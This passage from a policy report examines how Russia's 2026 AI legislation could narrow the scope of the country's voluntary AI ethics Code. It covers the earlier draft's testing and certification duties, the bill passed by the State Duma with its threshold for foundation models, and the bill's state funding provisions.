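New legislation could reduce what the Code covers, because the Code applies only where law and technical regulation have not settled a question. A draft AI law went out for public consultation in spring 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, it would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, federal security bodies to check "trusted" models, and the government to set a procedure for certifying quality. On these points, legal duties would have replaced the Code's advice, since the Code only encourages risk assessment and leaves certification voluntary.

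The bill that reached parliament has a different emphasis. The government submitted it on 25 June under the title "On supporting the development of artificial intelligence technologies", and the State Duma, the lower house, passed it on 9 July. It still needed the upper house's approval and the president's signature, and would then take effect in September, except for some provisions that start on 1 March 2027, according to Izvestia's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026). Whether Putin signed it is unconfirmed.

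At its first reading, the bill covered large foundation models, defined as general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters (Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026)). Many systems that a research centre or start-up builds would be smaller than that and remain under the Code alone. The law may have little immediate effect even on large models. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) describes it as a framework of general concepts and principles that leaves questions such as liability for later. The Code would matter less gradually, as the detailed rules arrive.

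Izvestia also reports that the law includes ethical norms. If these overlap with the Code, developers of large models will have to follow them whether or not they have signed it, so signing will matter less.

The law may matter more for funding. The bill defined state support measures for AI and promised support for "sovereign" and "national" models. This could give ministries a new basis for attaching conditions to AI funding, but the conditions would more naturally concern which models qualify than whether developers have signed the Code.
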